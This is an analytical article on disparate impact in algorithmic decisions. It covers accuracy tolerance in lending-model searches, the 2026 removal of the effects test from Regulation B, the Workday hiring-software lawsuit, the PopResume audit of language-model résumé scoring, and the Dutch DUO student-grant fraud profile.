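$$\text{choose the highest ratio, subject to: accuracy} \ge \text{current accuracy} - \text{tolerance}$$

Suppose a search produces three alternatives to a lender's current model:

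| Model | Correct predictions | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| B | 89.6% | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| C | 88.5% | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| D | 85.0% | 60% | 57% | 0.95 |

Gillis and colleagues report that few lenders have a fixed rule for the tolerance, but that three approaches recur. Some lenders accept a loss of one or two percentage points. Others accept any model within the current one's margin of error, or any model that still beats an older version of their own system. If the margin of error here is 0.6 points and last year's model was right 84% of the time, the results are:

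| Tolerance | Model chosen | Approvals per 1,000 black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of accuracy | Current | 420 |
| Within the margin of error | B | 450 |
| Two percentage points | C | 510 |
| Better than last year's model | D | 570 |

The choice of tolerance alone decides whether 150 more people in every 1,000 get a loan.

A tolerance in percentage points is also a poor measure of what the lender would lose. Model C makes 150 more mistakes than the current model in every 10,000 applications. Those mistakes would cost $75,000 if each meant turning away a customer who would have brought in $500, but $750,000 if each meant making a loan that lost $5,000.

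The law doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce disparities. Until 2026, the test in the official commentary on federal credit rules was whether the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. "As well" suggests no loss of accuracy, while "reasonably" suggests that a small loss is acceptable. Gillis and colleagues list other versions of the test, from "equally effective" to serving "the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". The lender could keep its current model under "equally effective", but Model D might replace it under the "same purpose" version.

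The search also treats all pathways together. Model C might have a better ratio because it gives less weight to income, while still penalising applicants for their college. A path-specific analysis would show the effect through college separately, which matters if people object to that pathway. Massachusetts barred that pathway for Earnest but set no target for the overall gap. Upstart's monitor looked for a smaller overall gap and still allowed college data.

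### How much accuracy Upstart should give up

The monitor found an alternative model that would have reduced the disparity for black applicants, and thought Upstart could probably have used it. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same search to future versions. Upstart accepted nearly everything the monitor proposed, but not the tolerance.

Under the monitor's approach, an alternative is good enough if its measured performance falls within the current model's likely range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. To see why this matters, suppose the lender tests the current model and Model B on the same 10,000 past applicants. The current model gets 9,000 right, or 90%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably between 89.4% and 90.6%. Model B gets 8,960 right,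 or 89.6%, so it passes the monitor's test.

But suppose the two models disagree on only 100 applicants, and the current model is right on 70 of them and Model B on 30. The difference is then 0.4 points, with a margin of error of only 0.2, because the models' other errors are identical and cancel out. Model B is almost certainly a little worse, and it fails Upstart's test.

Upstart has the better statistical argument because comparing models on the same people is more precise. But a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business, so the monitor has the better practical argument. In both approaches, the tolerance depends on how many applicants the lender tests, at least if the monitor's range reflects only sampling error. This is a weakness because the lender's needs don't change with the number tested. With a million applicants, the current model's margin of error would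 shrink to 0.06 points, and Model B would fail both tests.

It would make more sense to ask what the loss of accuracy costs. The monitor tried to estimate this and got mixed results. Alternative models would probably have brought Upstart more income directly, but their effects on the lenders and investors who supply the money might have hurt Upstart in turn. One alternative was almost as good as the current model at predicting default, and fell behind only when the test also covered early repayment.

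Upstart argued that it depends more on accuracy than an ordinary bank does, because its investors are very sensitive to errors. The monitor replied that the original model has been tuned to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so alternatives will usually score a little lower. It said a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, or might require it to give up more accuracy than the monitor had asked. The two sides never agreed, and Upstart decided for itself how much accuracy it would give up.

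### What a search can miss

A lender that compares hundreds of models on the same test sample and picks the one with the smallest disparity should check its choice on fresh data. That model's low disparity will be partly due to luck, and the gap may widen with new applicants.

A search may also show that the lender didn't have to choose between accuracy and a smaller disparity. Some of the most accurate models that Gillis and colleagues found came from techniques meant to reduce disparities. This is consistent with the monitor's experience, since a company that has already tuned its model heavily has less room to improve on both measures.

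Rejected applicants can't easily run such a search, yet in employment cases they must prove that an alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a rival to a large commercial model takes expensive computing and a lot of data, and that the company may withhold its data or its model as trade secrets.

They propose estimating a frontier, the lowest error any model could achieve at each level of disparity. If the company's model lies well away from the frontier, a better one is possible, even if nobody has built it. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits a formula to their results and uses it to predict the frontier for models as large as the company's. The company would still have to provide a small sample of its training data, the approximate size of its model and the amount of data it used.

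So far Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on artificial data, with one measure of error and one of disparity. A court would also have to accept a predicted curve in place of a working model. And if the company's model is on the frontier, any reduction in disparity will lower its accuracy, so the two sides will again have to argue about the tolerance.

### Detecting revealing inputs

Lenders also screen individual inputs for proxies, often by checking how strongly each one correlates with race. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) argues that an input can reveal race for a few people even when its average correlation with race is low. Sharma works at Upstart but writes in a personal capacity.

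College is a good example. Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants are black, but 85% of the applicants from one small college are. Most colleges reveal little about race, so the overall correlation may be low, but a flexible model can still single out graduates of that one college. Sharma's test therefore looks at an input's most revealing value. It flags the input if the group's share at that value reaches a threshold T:

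$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Here π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the lender requires. If B is 19, the threshold for a group that makes up 10% of applicants is 68%, so the test flags college as an input. The threshold varies with the group's size because a fixed one would protect small groups less. A fixed threshold of 95% would require evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half of applicants, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

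Unlike the monitor's definition of a close proxy, Sharma's test doesn't depend on whether the input predicts repayment. If graduates of the small college default more often for reasons unrelated to race, the monitor's test could clear the input while Sharma's would still flag it. Both tests cover only one input at a time.

A lender can adjust a revealing input instead of deleting it. For example, it could shorten very long credit histories so that they no longer reveal an applicant's age. Upstart already trims some time-related inputs for this reason. Sharma generalises the idea by training software to adjust a revealing input using the applicant's other data. The adjusted inputs gave better predictions than deletion did on artificial data and one public dataset.

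The lender still has to choose B, and Sharma suggests being guided by inputs that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. That would make an old decision to permit one pathway the standard for new decisions.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

Earnest and Upstart faced these questions while federal rules still recognised disparate impact in all kinds of lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and it has covered race since 1976. Regulation B, the act's implementing rule, recognised disparate impact claims under the name "effects test" from 1977 until April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test, a year after President Trump's executive order against disparate impact.

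The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on the wording of the act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to an action's consequences. The employment statute refers to practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act to those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act only bars lenders from discriminating "on the basis of" race and other attributes, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination.

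The CFPB shares the Office of Legal Counsel's worry that disparate impact liability encourages decisions based on race, and adds that such liability also discourages lenders from trying new methods. The revised rule still bars lenders from using a neutral factor as an intentional proxy. So in the CFPB's view, a lender may use the cohort default rate because it predicts repayment, but not to avoid graduates of historically black colleges.

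The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argues that "on the basis of" in the credit act does refer to effects. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer law organisation NCLC, points out that the Supreme Court used that phrase in Griggs, only a few years before Congress wrote the act. The CFPB replies that the Court also used "because of" in the same opinion, with no apparent difference in meaning. This is a fair reply, and the phrase alone doesn't settle much about whether the act covers effects.

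The critics have a stronger argument from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on home loans also simply forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the section allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that a neighboring section mentions effects, while nothing in the credit act does. The distinction is coherent, but oddly, nearly identical words would allow a disparate impact claim about a mortgage and rule one out for a student loan.

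Legislative history also favours the critics. A 1976 Senate report says Griggs and Albemarle should guide how courts apply the credit act. Supporters of the new rule object that Congress had written the key words two years earlier, but Congress re-enacted the whole act in 1976. The CFPB's better argument is that a committee report isn't law and can't add what the text leaves out. Lower courts give limited guidance, because only one federal appeals court has directly held that the act allows these claims, while others have assumed it.

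Mortgages and other loans secured on a home remain subject to disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Student loans, credit cards and most car loans don't fall under that act, so borrowers have to rely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong protections. Lenders must still give rejected applicants specific reasons.

In its case against Earnest, the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that using the cohort default rate broke the federal credit act, and therefore state law, but also that it was an unfair practice under state law in its own right. Only the first argument would now require a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the act. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive practices, though Gillis and colleagues note that seven states exempt most lenders. Under the federal unfairness test, a practice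 is unlawful if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. A graduate can't go back and attend a different college, but the lender could argue that more accurate pricing benefits other borrowers.

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule. One of them, the consulting firm BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship, and Relman Colfax is among the firms representing the plaintiffs. They argue that the rule contradicts the act and that the CFPB didn't follow the required procedure. They must also show that the rule harms them, and the Alliance says that lenders will stop working with it on disparate impact (Mayer Brown, 2026).

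The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

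## Résumé screening: the Workday lawsuit and a test of language models

Upstart agreed to let a monitor examine its lending model, but job applicants who suspect hiring software of discrimination seldom get it examined. Since 2017 Derek Mobley, a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, has applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that handle applications through Workday, a California software firm. He once applied at 12:55 in the morning and was rejected within the hour, which suggested that no person had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

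Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes Mobley v. Workday as the first case to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. It cites surveys showing that more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, and suggests that lawsuits are rare partly because applicants often don't know that software screened them.

### The pathways in dispute

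One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Employers can switch it off. Mobley alleges that another tool learns from an employer's current staff and past choices, and so recommends fewer people from groups the employer has tended to reject. Other applicants have since joined him, and the suit now covers race, sex, age and disability.

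The disability claims describe the most specific pathways:

$$\text{depression or anxiety} \rightarrow \text{personality test} \rightarrow \text{recommendation}$$

$$\text{physical illness} \rightarrow \text{gap in employment} \rightarrow \text{recommendation}$$

The second comes from a plaintiff who survived cancer and has asthma. According to HR Dive (2026), the applicants allege that Workday's tools use employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, all of which are common with such conditions.

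Workday denies the claims and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", as HR Dive reports. But a gap in employment can be a sign of both illness and less experience. Suppose two accountants have each worked for eight years, and one of them also took a year off for cancer treatment. Software that counts only years of work would rank them equally, but software that also deducts points for the gap would rank the cancer survivor lower. Disability law forbids criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless they are job related and consistent with business necessity, so anyone defending the deduction would have to show why the gap matters for the job once years of experience are counted.

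### What the court has decided

Most of the rulings so far concern who may sue, under which law and with what evidence:

| Date | Ruling | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Mobley's own rejections don't show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity | Whether a more detailed complaint could succeed |
| July 2024 | A software vendor can be liable as the employers' agent | Whether Workday's tools screen people as he alleges |
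| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join the age claim as a group | Whether the group stays together once the evidence is in |
| March 2026 | Job applicants may bring disparate impact claims about age | Whether the appeals court agrees |
| May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias-testing data | What the tests found |
| June 2026 | California law can cover applicants elsewhere, and the claim about employment gaps may proceed | Whether the software penalises gaps |

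Workday argued in 2024 that employment law didn't apply to it because it was only a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejects this because the statutes define an employer to include "any agent". Judge Rita Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knows its tool rejects every graduate of historically black colleges and sells it without telling employers. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about this couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, so apparently nobody would be liable if the vendor weren't. The ruling matters for causal pathways because the vendor may be the only party that knows which pathways its software uses.

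In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. It pointed out that Congress had failed to pass bills that would have covered applicants, and that two federal appeals courts had agreed with its reading. Judge Lin rejected this argument in March. She wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed bills, and she gave weight to the EEOC's longstanding view that the law covers applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's running page on the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

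The June ruling gives the applicants some protection if federal law changes. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that California's discrimination law can apply because Workday allegedly designed its tools and ran the screening from its headquarters there. Two weeks before the ruling, the Office of Legal Counsel had called for changes to disparate impact under Title VII. Morenoff (2026) describes these changes as the minimum the Office thinks the Constitution demands. They would threaten the federal race and sex claims but not the state claims. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

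No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage any protected group. Courts also have not decided which inputs would cause such a disadvantage, or whether Workday could justify using them.

### Naming the practice

A plaintiff can't win a disparate impact case just by showing that a company hires few black people. Title VII requires plaintiffs to identify the practice responsible, because otherwise an employer might have to defend everything that shapes its workforce, including who chooses to apply. An exception added in 1991 lets a court treat a whole process as one practice, but only if the plaintiff proves that the elements of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis".

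At first, Mobley failed to identify a practice. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports that the court couldn't tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was complaining about. By May 2025, he had identified one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the use of Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and can ignore them. Lin answered that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over forty, is the same for everyone in the group.

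That was a preliminary ruling on whether applicants could proceed together, and Workday can still argue that the system is too broad to count as a practice. It can cite Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), in which older police officers lost a disparate impact case because they challenged a whole pay plan without identifying anything specific in it that harmed them. The Supreme Court also held in that case that the 1991 amendments don't apply to age claims, so the exception for inseparable processes covers the race and sex claims against Workday but not the age claim.

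The applicants can reply that a scoring model is more like an exam than a pay plan. In Connecticut v. Teal, the challenged practice was a written exam, and nobody had to identify which questions black candidates got wrong. The comparison seems right for a tool that gives each applicant one result. It is less convincing for Workday's products as a group, since Candidate Skills Match is separate from the products Workday acquired when it bought HiredScore in 2024. An expert could study each tool separately, so a court might refuse to treat them as one practice.

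Whether one can separate the inputs within a single model is harder to say. An expert with access can delete one input at a time, but this can miss the disparity altogether. Suppose a model recommends 80% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones, and it can recognise older applicants either by their graduation year or by the length of their job history. The expert gets these results:

| Information deleted | Older applicants recommended | Gap |
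|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40 points |
| Graduation year | 40% | 40 points |
| Job history | 40% | 40 points |
| Both | 80% | None |

Neither input causes the gap by itself, because the model can use the other one instead. A court that insisted on a single input would find no unlawful practice, even though the model treats older applicants much worse. The two elements are separable if "separation for analysis" only means being able to delete them one at a time. It makes more sense to read the phrase as being able to measure what each element contributes, since the point is to find out which one causes the disparity, and on that reading these two can't be separated.

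Treating the model as one practice can also help Workday later in the case. Under Title VII, Workday would have to justify the score as a whole, which it might do with a validation study showing that people with higher scores do better work. The score could pass even if it included an indefensible penalty for employment gaps, because the other inputs might predict performance well enough to offset it. The applicants would then need to propose the same model without the penalty as a less discriminatory alternative. So even if they don't have to identify the pathway that causes the disparity at the start of the case, they would probably have to by the end.

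The age claim is easier to defend against. A defendant must prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but under Smith it need not rule out the availability of a less harmful method. Screening on the same graduation year or job history could therefore be easier to defend against an older applicant's claim than against a black applicant's.

### Who can test the model

To prove that the software used a particular causal pathway, the applicants need data on who applied and what happened to them, or a way to run altered applications through the software. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests served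 mainly to provide legal advice, and the company hadn't given the results to a regulator.

Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias. The applicants argued that the company couldn't advertise the tests and also keep them secret. Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests outside court didn't waive the privilege, so Workday can withhold the results from the applicants.

Beeler also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand the data from its customers. Some customers responded to the applicants' subpoenas by telling the applicants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to agree on a solution.

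The applicants won access to the workforce reports Workday files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These reports may show whether the company knew of possible disparities. But the standard report, the EEO-1, counts workers by race and sex, not age, so it is little help with the age claim, which covers the largest group of applicants. It also omits rejected applicants, and testing a screening tool requires data on them.

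Workday's tests are privileged, so for now only Workday knows what they found. An expert for the applicants could run new tests on the same question if the applicants obtained the necessary access. Workday may need test results as evidence if the court asks it to justify a disparity, and it would have difficulty relying on favourable results at trial while withholding the rest.

Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. A real argument for the privilege is that companies might test less if every result could end up in court. But if companies follow this advice, the best evidence about barred pathways will usually be in files that applicants can't see. Massachusetts avoided this problem in its settlement with Earnest, which requires regular testing and reports to the attorney general.

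### The PopResume experiment

Researchers can test a model without a court's permission by writing the résumés themselves. PopResume, which Yu and colleagues published in 2026, contains 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations: 17,632 for nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and auditors, and 5,910 for construction labourers.

In most earlier tests, researchers changed the name on a résumé. Yu and colleagues wanted men's and women's résumés to differ as they do in the American workforce. They took each person's sex, race, age, state and education from a census survey, and used a long-running study of households to predict years of experience. They drew first names from Social Security records according to sex and age, and surnames from census data according to race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with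 invented schools and employers.

They divided the mediators into qualifications (education and experience), which they treated as permitted, and demographic proxies (first name, surname and state), which they treated as barred. Age was a confounder.

Language models gave each résumé a score from 0 to 100 for how well it suited the job. To see how the effects work, let group 0 be women and group 1 men, and let S(q, p) be the average score when sex is set to male on the direct pathway, qualifications are those of group q, and proxies are those of group p. The effects are:

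$$\text{direct} = S(0,0) - \text{women's average score}$$

$$\text{through qualifications} = \tfrac{1}{2}[S(1,0) - S(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[S(1,1) - S(0,1)]$$

$$\text{through proxies} = \tfrac{1}{2}[S(0,1) - S(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[S(1,1) - S(1,0)]$$

Suppose women's average score is 60, S(0,0) is 61, S(1,0) is 65, S(0,1) is 62 and S(1,1) is 68. The direct effect is 1 point (61 − 60). Men's qualifications add 4 points with women's names (65 − 61) and 6 points with men's names (68 − 62), so the effect through qualifications is the average of the two, 5 points. The effect through proxies, averaged the same way, is 2 points. The three effects add up to the total effect of 8 points.

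Yu and colleagues presented résumés in three formats: plain text, an image, and an image with a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Four models scored the résumés in each format. With five occupations and two protected attributes, sex and race, this made 120 evaluations. In 80 of them, the résumé had no photo and didn't state the applicant's sex or race.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several small open models. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the results are more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to current screening software. The study also can't test the main claims against Workday, because the imaginary applicants are between 18 and 44 and the data have no variable for illness or a break in employment.

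Four results show how the effects can combine. In the first three rows, positive numbers favour men over women, and in the last row they favour white applicants over others:

| Model and job | Direct | Through qualifications | Through name and state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, teachers | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
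| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | 5.25 | 2.03 | −6.21 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini, construction labourers (race) | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.35 |

In the first row, men gain from their qualifications, but women gain almost exactly as much through the other two pathways. Yu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in 6 of the 120 evaluations, where direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and the total effect was not significant. An audit that compared only the average scores of men and women would miss these effects. An employer that removed the two barred effects would create a gap of about 1.6 points in men's favour, which it would have to justify.

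Both kinds of mediator (qualifications, and names and states) had a significant effect in 53 of the 120 evaluations. Only qualifications did in 6, and only names and states did in another 6. A direct effect appeared in 49 of the 80 evaluations in which the résumé didn't openly reveal sex or race, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

Those 49 effects range from 0.03 to 5.5 points out of 100. With more than 60,000 résumés, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Whether it matters depends on how many applicants score close to the employer's cut-off, and the experiment didn't use a cut-off.

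Adding a photo clearly increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was in the scores that InternVL2, a small open model, gave construction labourers. The direct effect favoured men by 0.14 points without photos and by 7.36 with them.

### What a direct effect means here

The meaning of the direct pathway is less clear here because the résumés don't state the applicant's sex. Yu and colleagues attribute the 49 direct effects to the models inferring sex or race from other details, such as names or education, and using those inferences. But a model that infers sex from a name is responding to the name, so the effect should count as part of the pathway through proxies.

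The true direct effect of the applicant's sex in the 80 evaluations should be zero. The rules that produced the text used only the job and the applicant's age, education, experience, names and state, plus random details. If all of these stay the same, changing the applicant's sex doesn't change the text the model reads.

Yu and colleagues simplified the mediators before estimating the effects, which is why the measured effects aren't zero. They sorted first names into typical of men, typical of women or neutral, grouped the states into four regions, and reduced seven levels of education to three. Differences within these categories can then look like a direct effect.

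Suppose a model looks only at education, and gives 70 points for a bachelor's degree and 60 for a shorter associate's degree. PopResume puts both degrees in the middle category. If 80% of the men in that category have a bachelor's degree, compared with 60% of the women, their average scores are:

$$\text{men: } 0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 60 = 68$$

$$\text{women: } 0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 60 = 66$$

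The men and women appear to have the same education, so the analyst reports a direct effect of 2 points, even though the whole difference came through education, the pathway the analyst had permitted.

Another difficulty is that a first name usually reveals a person's sex, so there are few men with typically female names to compare with women who have them. This may explain the result for accountants, where a direct effect of 5.25 and a proxy effect of −6.21 nearly cancel out. The data may support a much more reliable estimate of their sum than of either effect alone.

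By contrast, the analysis doesn't list the photos as a mediator, so any reaction to an applicant's face counts as a direct effect. This is reasonable if nobody wants to permit such reactions.

Yu and colleagues suggest checking their method on models with a known bias built in, but leave this for future work. The 80 evaluations are already a partial check, and the 49 direct effects suggest that the method struggles to separate the pathways. The models responded to something associated with sex or race, but these figures don't show that it was sex or race itself.

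Anyone who can run the model can test it more directly by rescoring each résumé with only the name changed. Yu and colleagues object that swapping names breaks the natural links between names and other attributes. That objection matters for estimating how large a gap would be among real applicants, but not for testing whether a model reacts to names. Using many names would show whether the model reacts to what they suggest about sex or to a few unusual names.

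A recruiter who reads a woman's name and marks her down because of her sex commits disparate treatment, even if no form asked for her sex. The law is less clear when an employer's software does the same thing without the employer's knowledge. Workday's lawyer said that an unaware employer couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. The applicant could still allege disparate impact, and the employer would struggle to explain how a first name is job related.

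### Whether education is a qualification

PopResume assumes that education is a business necessity. In Griggs, the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement because the employer had assumed the same thing and couldn't prove it. The assumption is safe for nurses, who need particular training to get a licence, but much less safe for construction labourers.

GPT-4o-mini scored white applicants for construction labourer jobs 0.35 points higher than others, and the only significant pathway ran through education and experience. Yu and colleagues therefore count this as one of six cases of "disparities driven by legitimate qualifications". They add that an employer would have to demonstrate business necessity, but calling the qualifications legitimate already assumes what a court would examine. The experiment can't establish it, because the résumés contain no measure of how well anyone does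 the job.

The effect is small, and it combines education with experience. An employer might be able to show that labourers with five years on building sites work better than beginners, but not that labourers with a college degree work better than those without one. The employer and anyone challenging the score would both need separate estimates for education and experience.

Yu and colleagues call the pathway through names and addresses impermissible under Title VII. That is fair for names, but an address is a neutral factor that an employer may try to justify. A hospital, for example, might have a good reason to prefer nurses who live in its state and are already licensed there.

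Other audit tools depend on the same kind of list. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides inputs into merit and protected proxies, sets the proxies to the values of the advantaged group, and scores each person again. The tool flags any decision that changes. This needs only two scores per person and could help an applicant contest an individual rejection. Barach tested it on census income records and the COMPAS data rather than on real job applications.

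Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but didn't raise the ratio of their selection rates to four-fifths. Barach explains that the merit inputs still correlate with the protected attributes, and treats this as a limitation of the method. Whether it is a limitation depends on whether the job requires those inputs, which for the census records included education and weekly hours. If it does, some of the remaining gap may be lawful, but if it doesn't, they shouldn't have been classified as merit.

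### Permitted pathways in generated text

The same choice arises when language models write profiles of people. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* gives the example of an analyst who wants invented applicants for testing an employment service. The analyst gives a model each applicant's sex and age and asks it to write a story that includes the applicant's education, employment and salary. The analyst allows sex to affect employment and salary through education, but not directly.

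The method starts with survey data on real people and a causal graph. The user chooses which effects to remove and which to keep, and the method adjusts the data accordingly. It then draws a set of values for each imaginary person and prompts the language model, without retraining it, to write a story that includes those values. An imaginary woman's income therefore comes from the adjusted data rather than from the model.

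A user who permits one mediator may also have to permit the mediators that affect it. Suppose sex affects education, and education affects employment. A user who permits employment as a reason for a salary gap must then either permit education too or make stronger assumptions. Otherwise, the method may be unable to identify which part of the effect to keep.

The paper tests the method with four language models on three sets of survey data and one artificial population. When the method removed every effect, none of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant gap between groups. When it allowed effects through education, part of the salary gap between men and women remained, as the analyst had asked.

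This works for invented people because the method sets their attributes. An employer screening a real applicant has to take the person's education as it is and decide how much weight to give it. The stories could still help test screening software. But if their author permits the pathway through education, the stories will contain any educational gap in the survey data, and the employer will still have to show that the job requires the education.

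## Dutch student grants: a fraud risk profile under European law

The applicants suing Workday still don't know what its software measures, but in a recent Dutch case the scoring rules are public. Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. The agency that pays it, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), sends inspectors to check whether some of them live where they say they do. From 2012 to June 2023 it used a risk profile to help choose whom to visit, and most of the students it chose had a migration background.

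The profile was a fixed formula, not machine learning. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an outside review that DUO commissioned, traces it to a pilot with benefit fraud investigators in 2009. They picked the factors from experience, common sense and a search through lists of students for suspicious patterns. DUO set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, but didn't document its reasoning. The formula was:

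$$\text{score} = \text{education weight} \times (\text{age and distance points} + \text{record-check points})$$

The education weight was 1.2 for the lowest two levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the upper two, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. Younger students and those living close to their parents generally got more points, and a comparison of dates in DUO's records and the population register could add more. If two students each have 50 points before weighting, the one at the lowest vocational level scores 60 and the one at a research university scores 40.

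DUO's staff then worked through the students in each region, roughly from the highest score to the lowest, and decided whom to visit. Their instructions were to look for students living near their parents or in crowded homes, among other things, and to skip student houses. If the inspectors concluded that a student didn't live at the address, DUO reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

Migration background could therefore affect the checks at two stages:

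$$\text{background} \rightarrow \text{education, distance} \rightarrow \text{score} \rightarrow \text{check}$$

$$\text{background} \rightarrow \text{living situation} \rightarrow \text{staff's choice} \rightarrow \text{check}$$

### What the audits found

The case began in 2023, when journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had helped in these disputes had a migration background. Students who find a lawyer aren't a random sample, so this was a reason to investigate rather than proof. The first audit couldn't settle the matter because it had no data on students' origins.

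The national statistics office supplied those data in May 2024. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) covers all 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014. Of these, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The formula rated them high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a check 6.2 times as often (about 3.2% compared with 0.5%).

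Most of the disparity therefore arose after the formula had rated the students. Even among students rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and the instructions may explain much of the difference. But the lists staff worked from included students' names, so a direct pathway from background to selection remains possible. DUO could have tested for this pathway by giving staff the same files under different names.

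In 2019, the formula rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, but this average hid a difference within the group. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants were overrepresented in the high-risk categories, while the formula put many of the migrants in a separate "unknown" category because DUO didn't know their parents' address. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that opposing biases can cancel out in this way. Staff still selected the group as a whole 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

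In 2014, students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse. Since they were 6.2 times as likely to be checked, they must have been cleared only about half as often when checked. DUO might take this as evidence that it was checking the right students. It could also mean that inspectors judged them more harshly, which Algorithm Audit had no way to examine. DUO's random checks were too few to show whether misuse was more common in one group than in the other.

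### The apology and the repayments

The education minister and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024. On 29 October a district court in Overijssel overturned a decision against one student. It ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because a discriminatory selection process had led to the visit.

The Dutch data protection authority published its own findings on 11 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable reports that the authority concluded DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had therefore used students' personal data unlawfully.

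The same month, the government decided to cancel every fine and repayment order that had resulted from the profile since 2012. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, the education minister's letter to parliament, puts the cost at just over €47 million for about 10,000 students, plus €14 million to carry out the decision. DUO began repaying students in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028.

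In April 2026 the state also accepted liability for the harm it had caused. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the planned compensation:

| Students | Number | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Fined or ordered to repay | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited but not penalised | About 12,000 | €500 |
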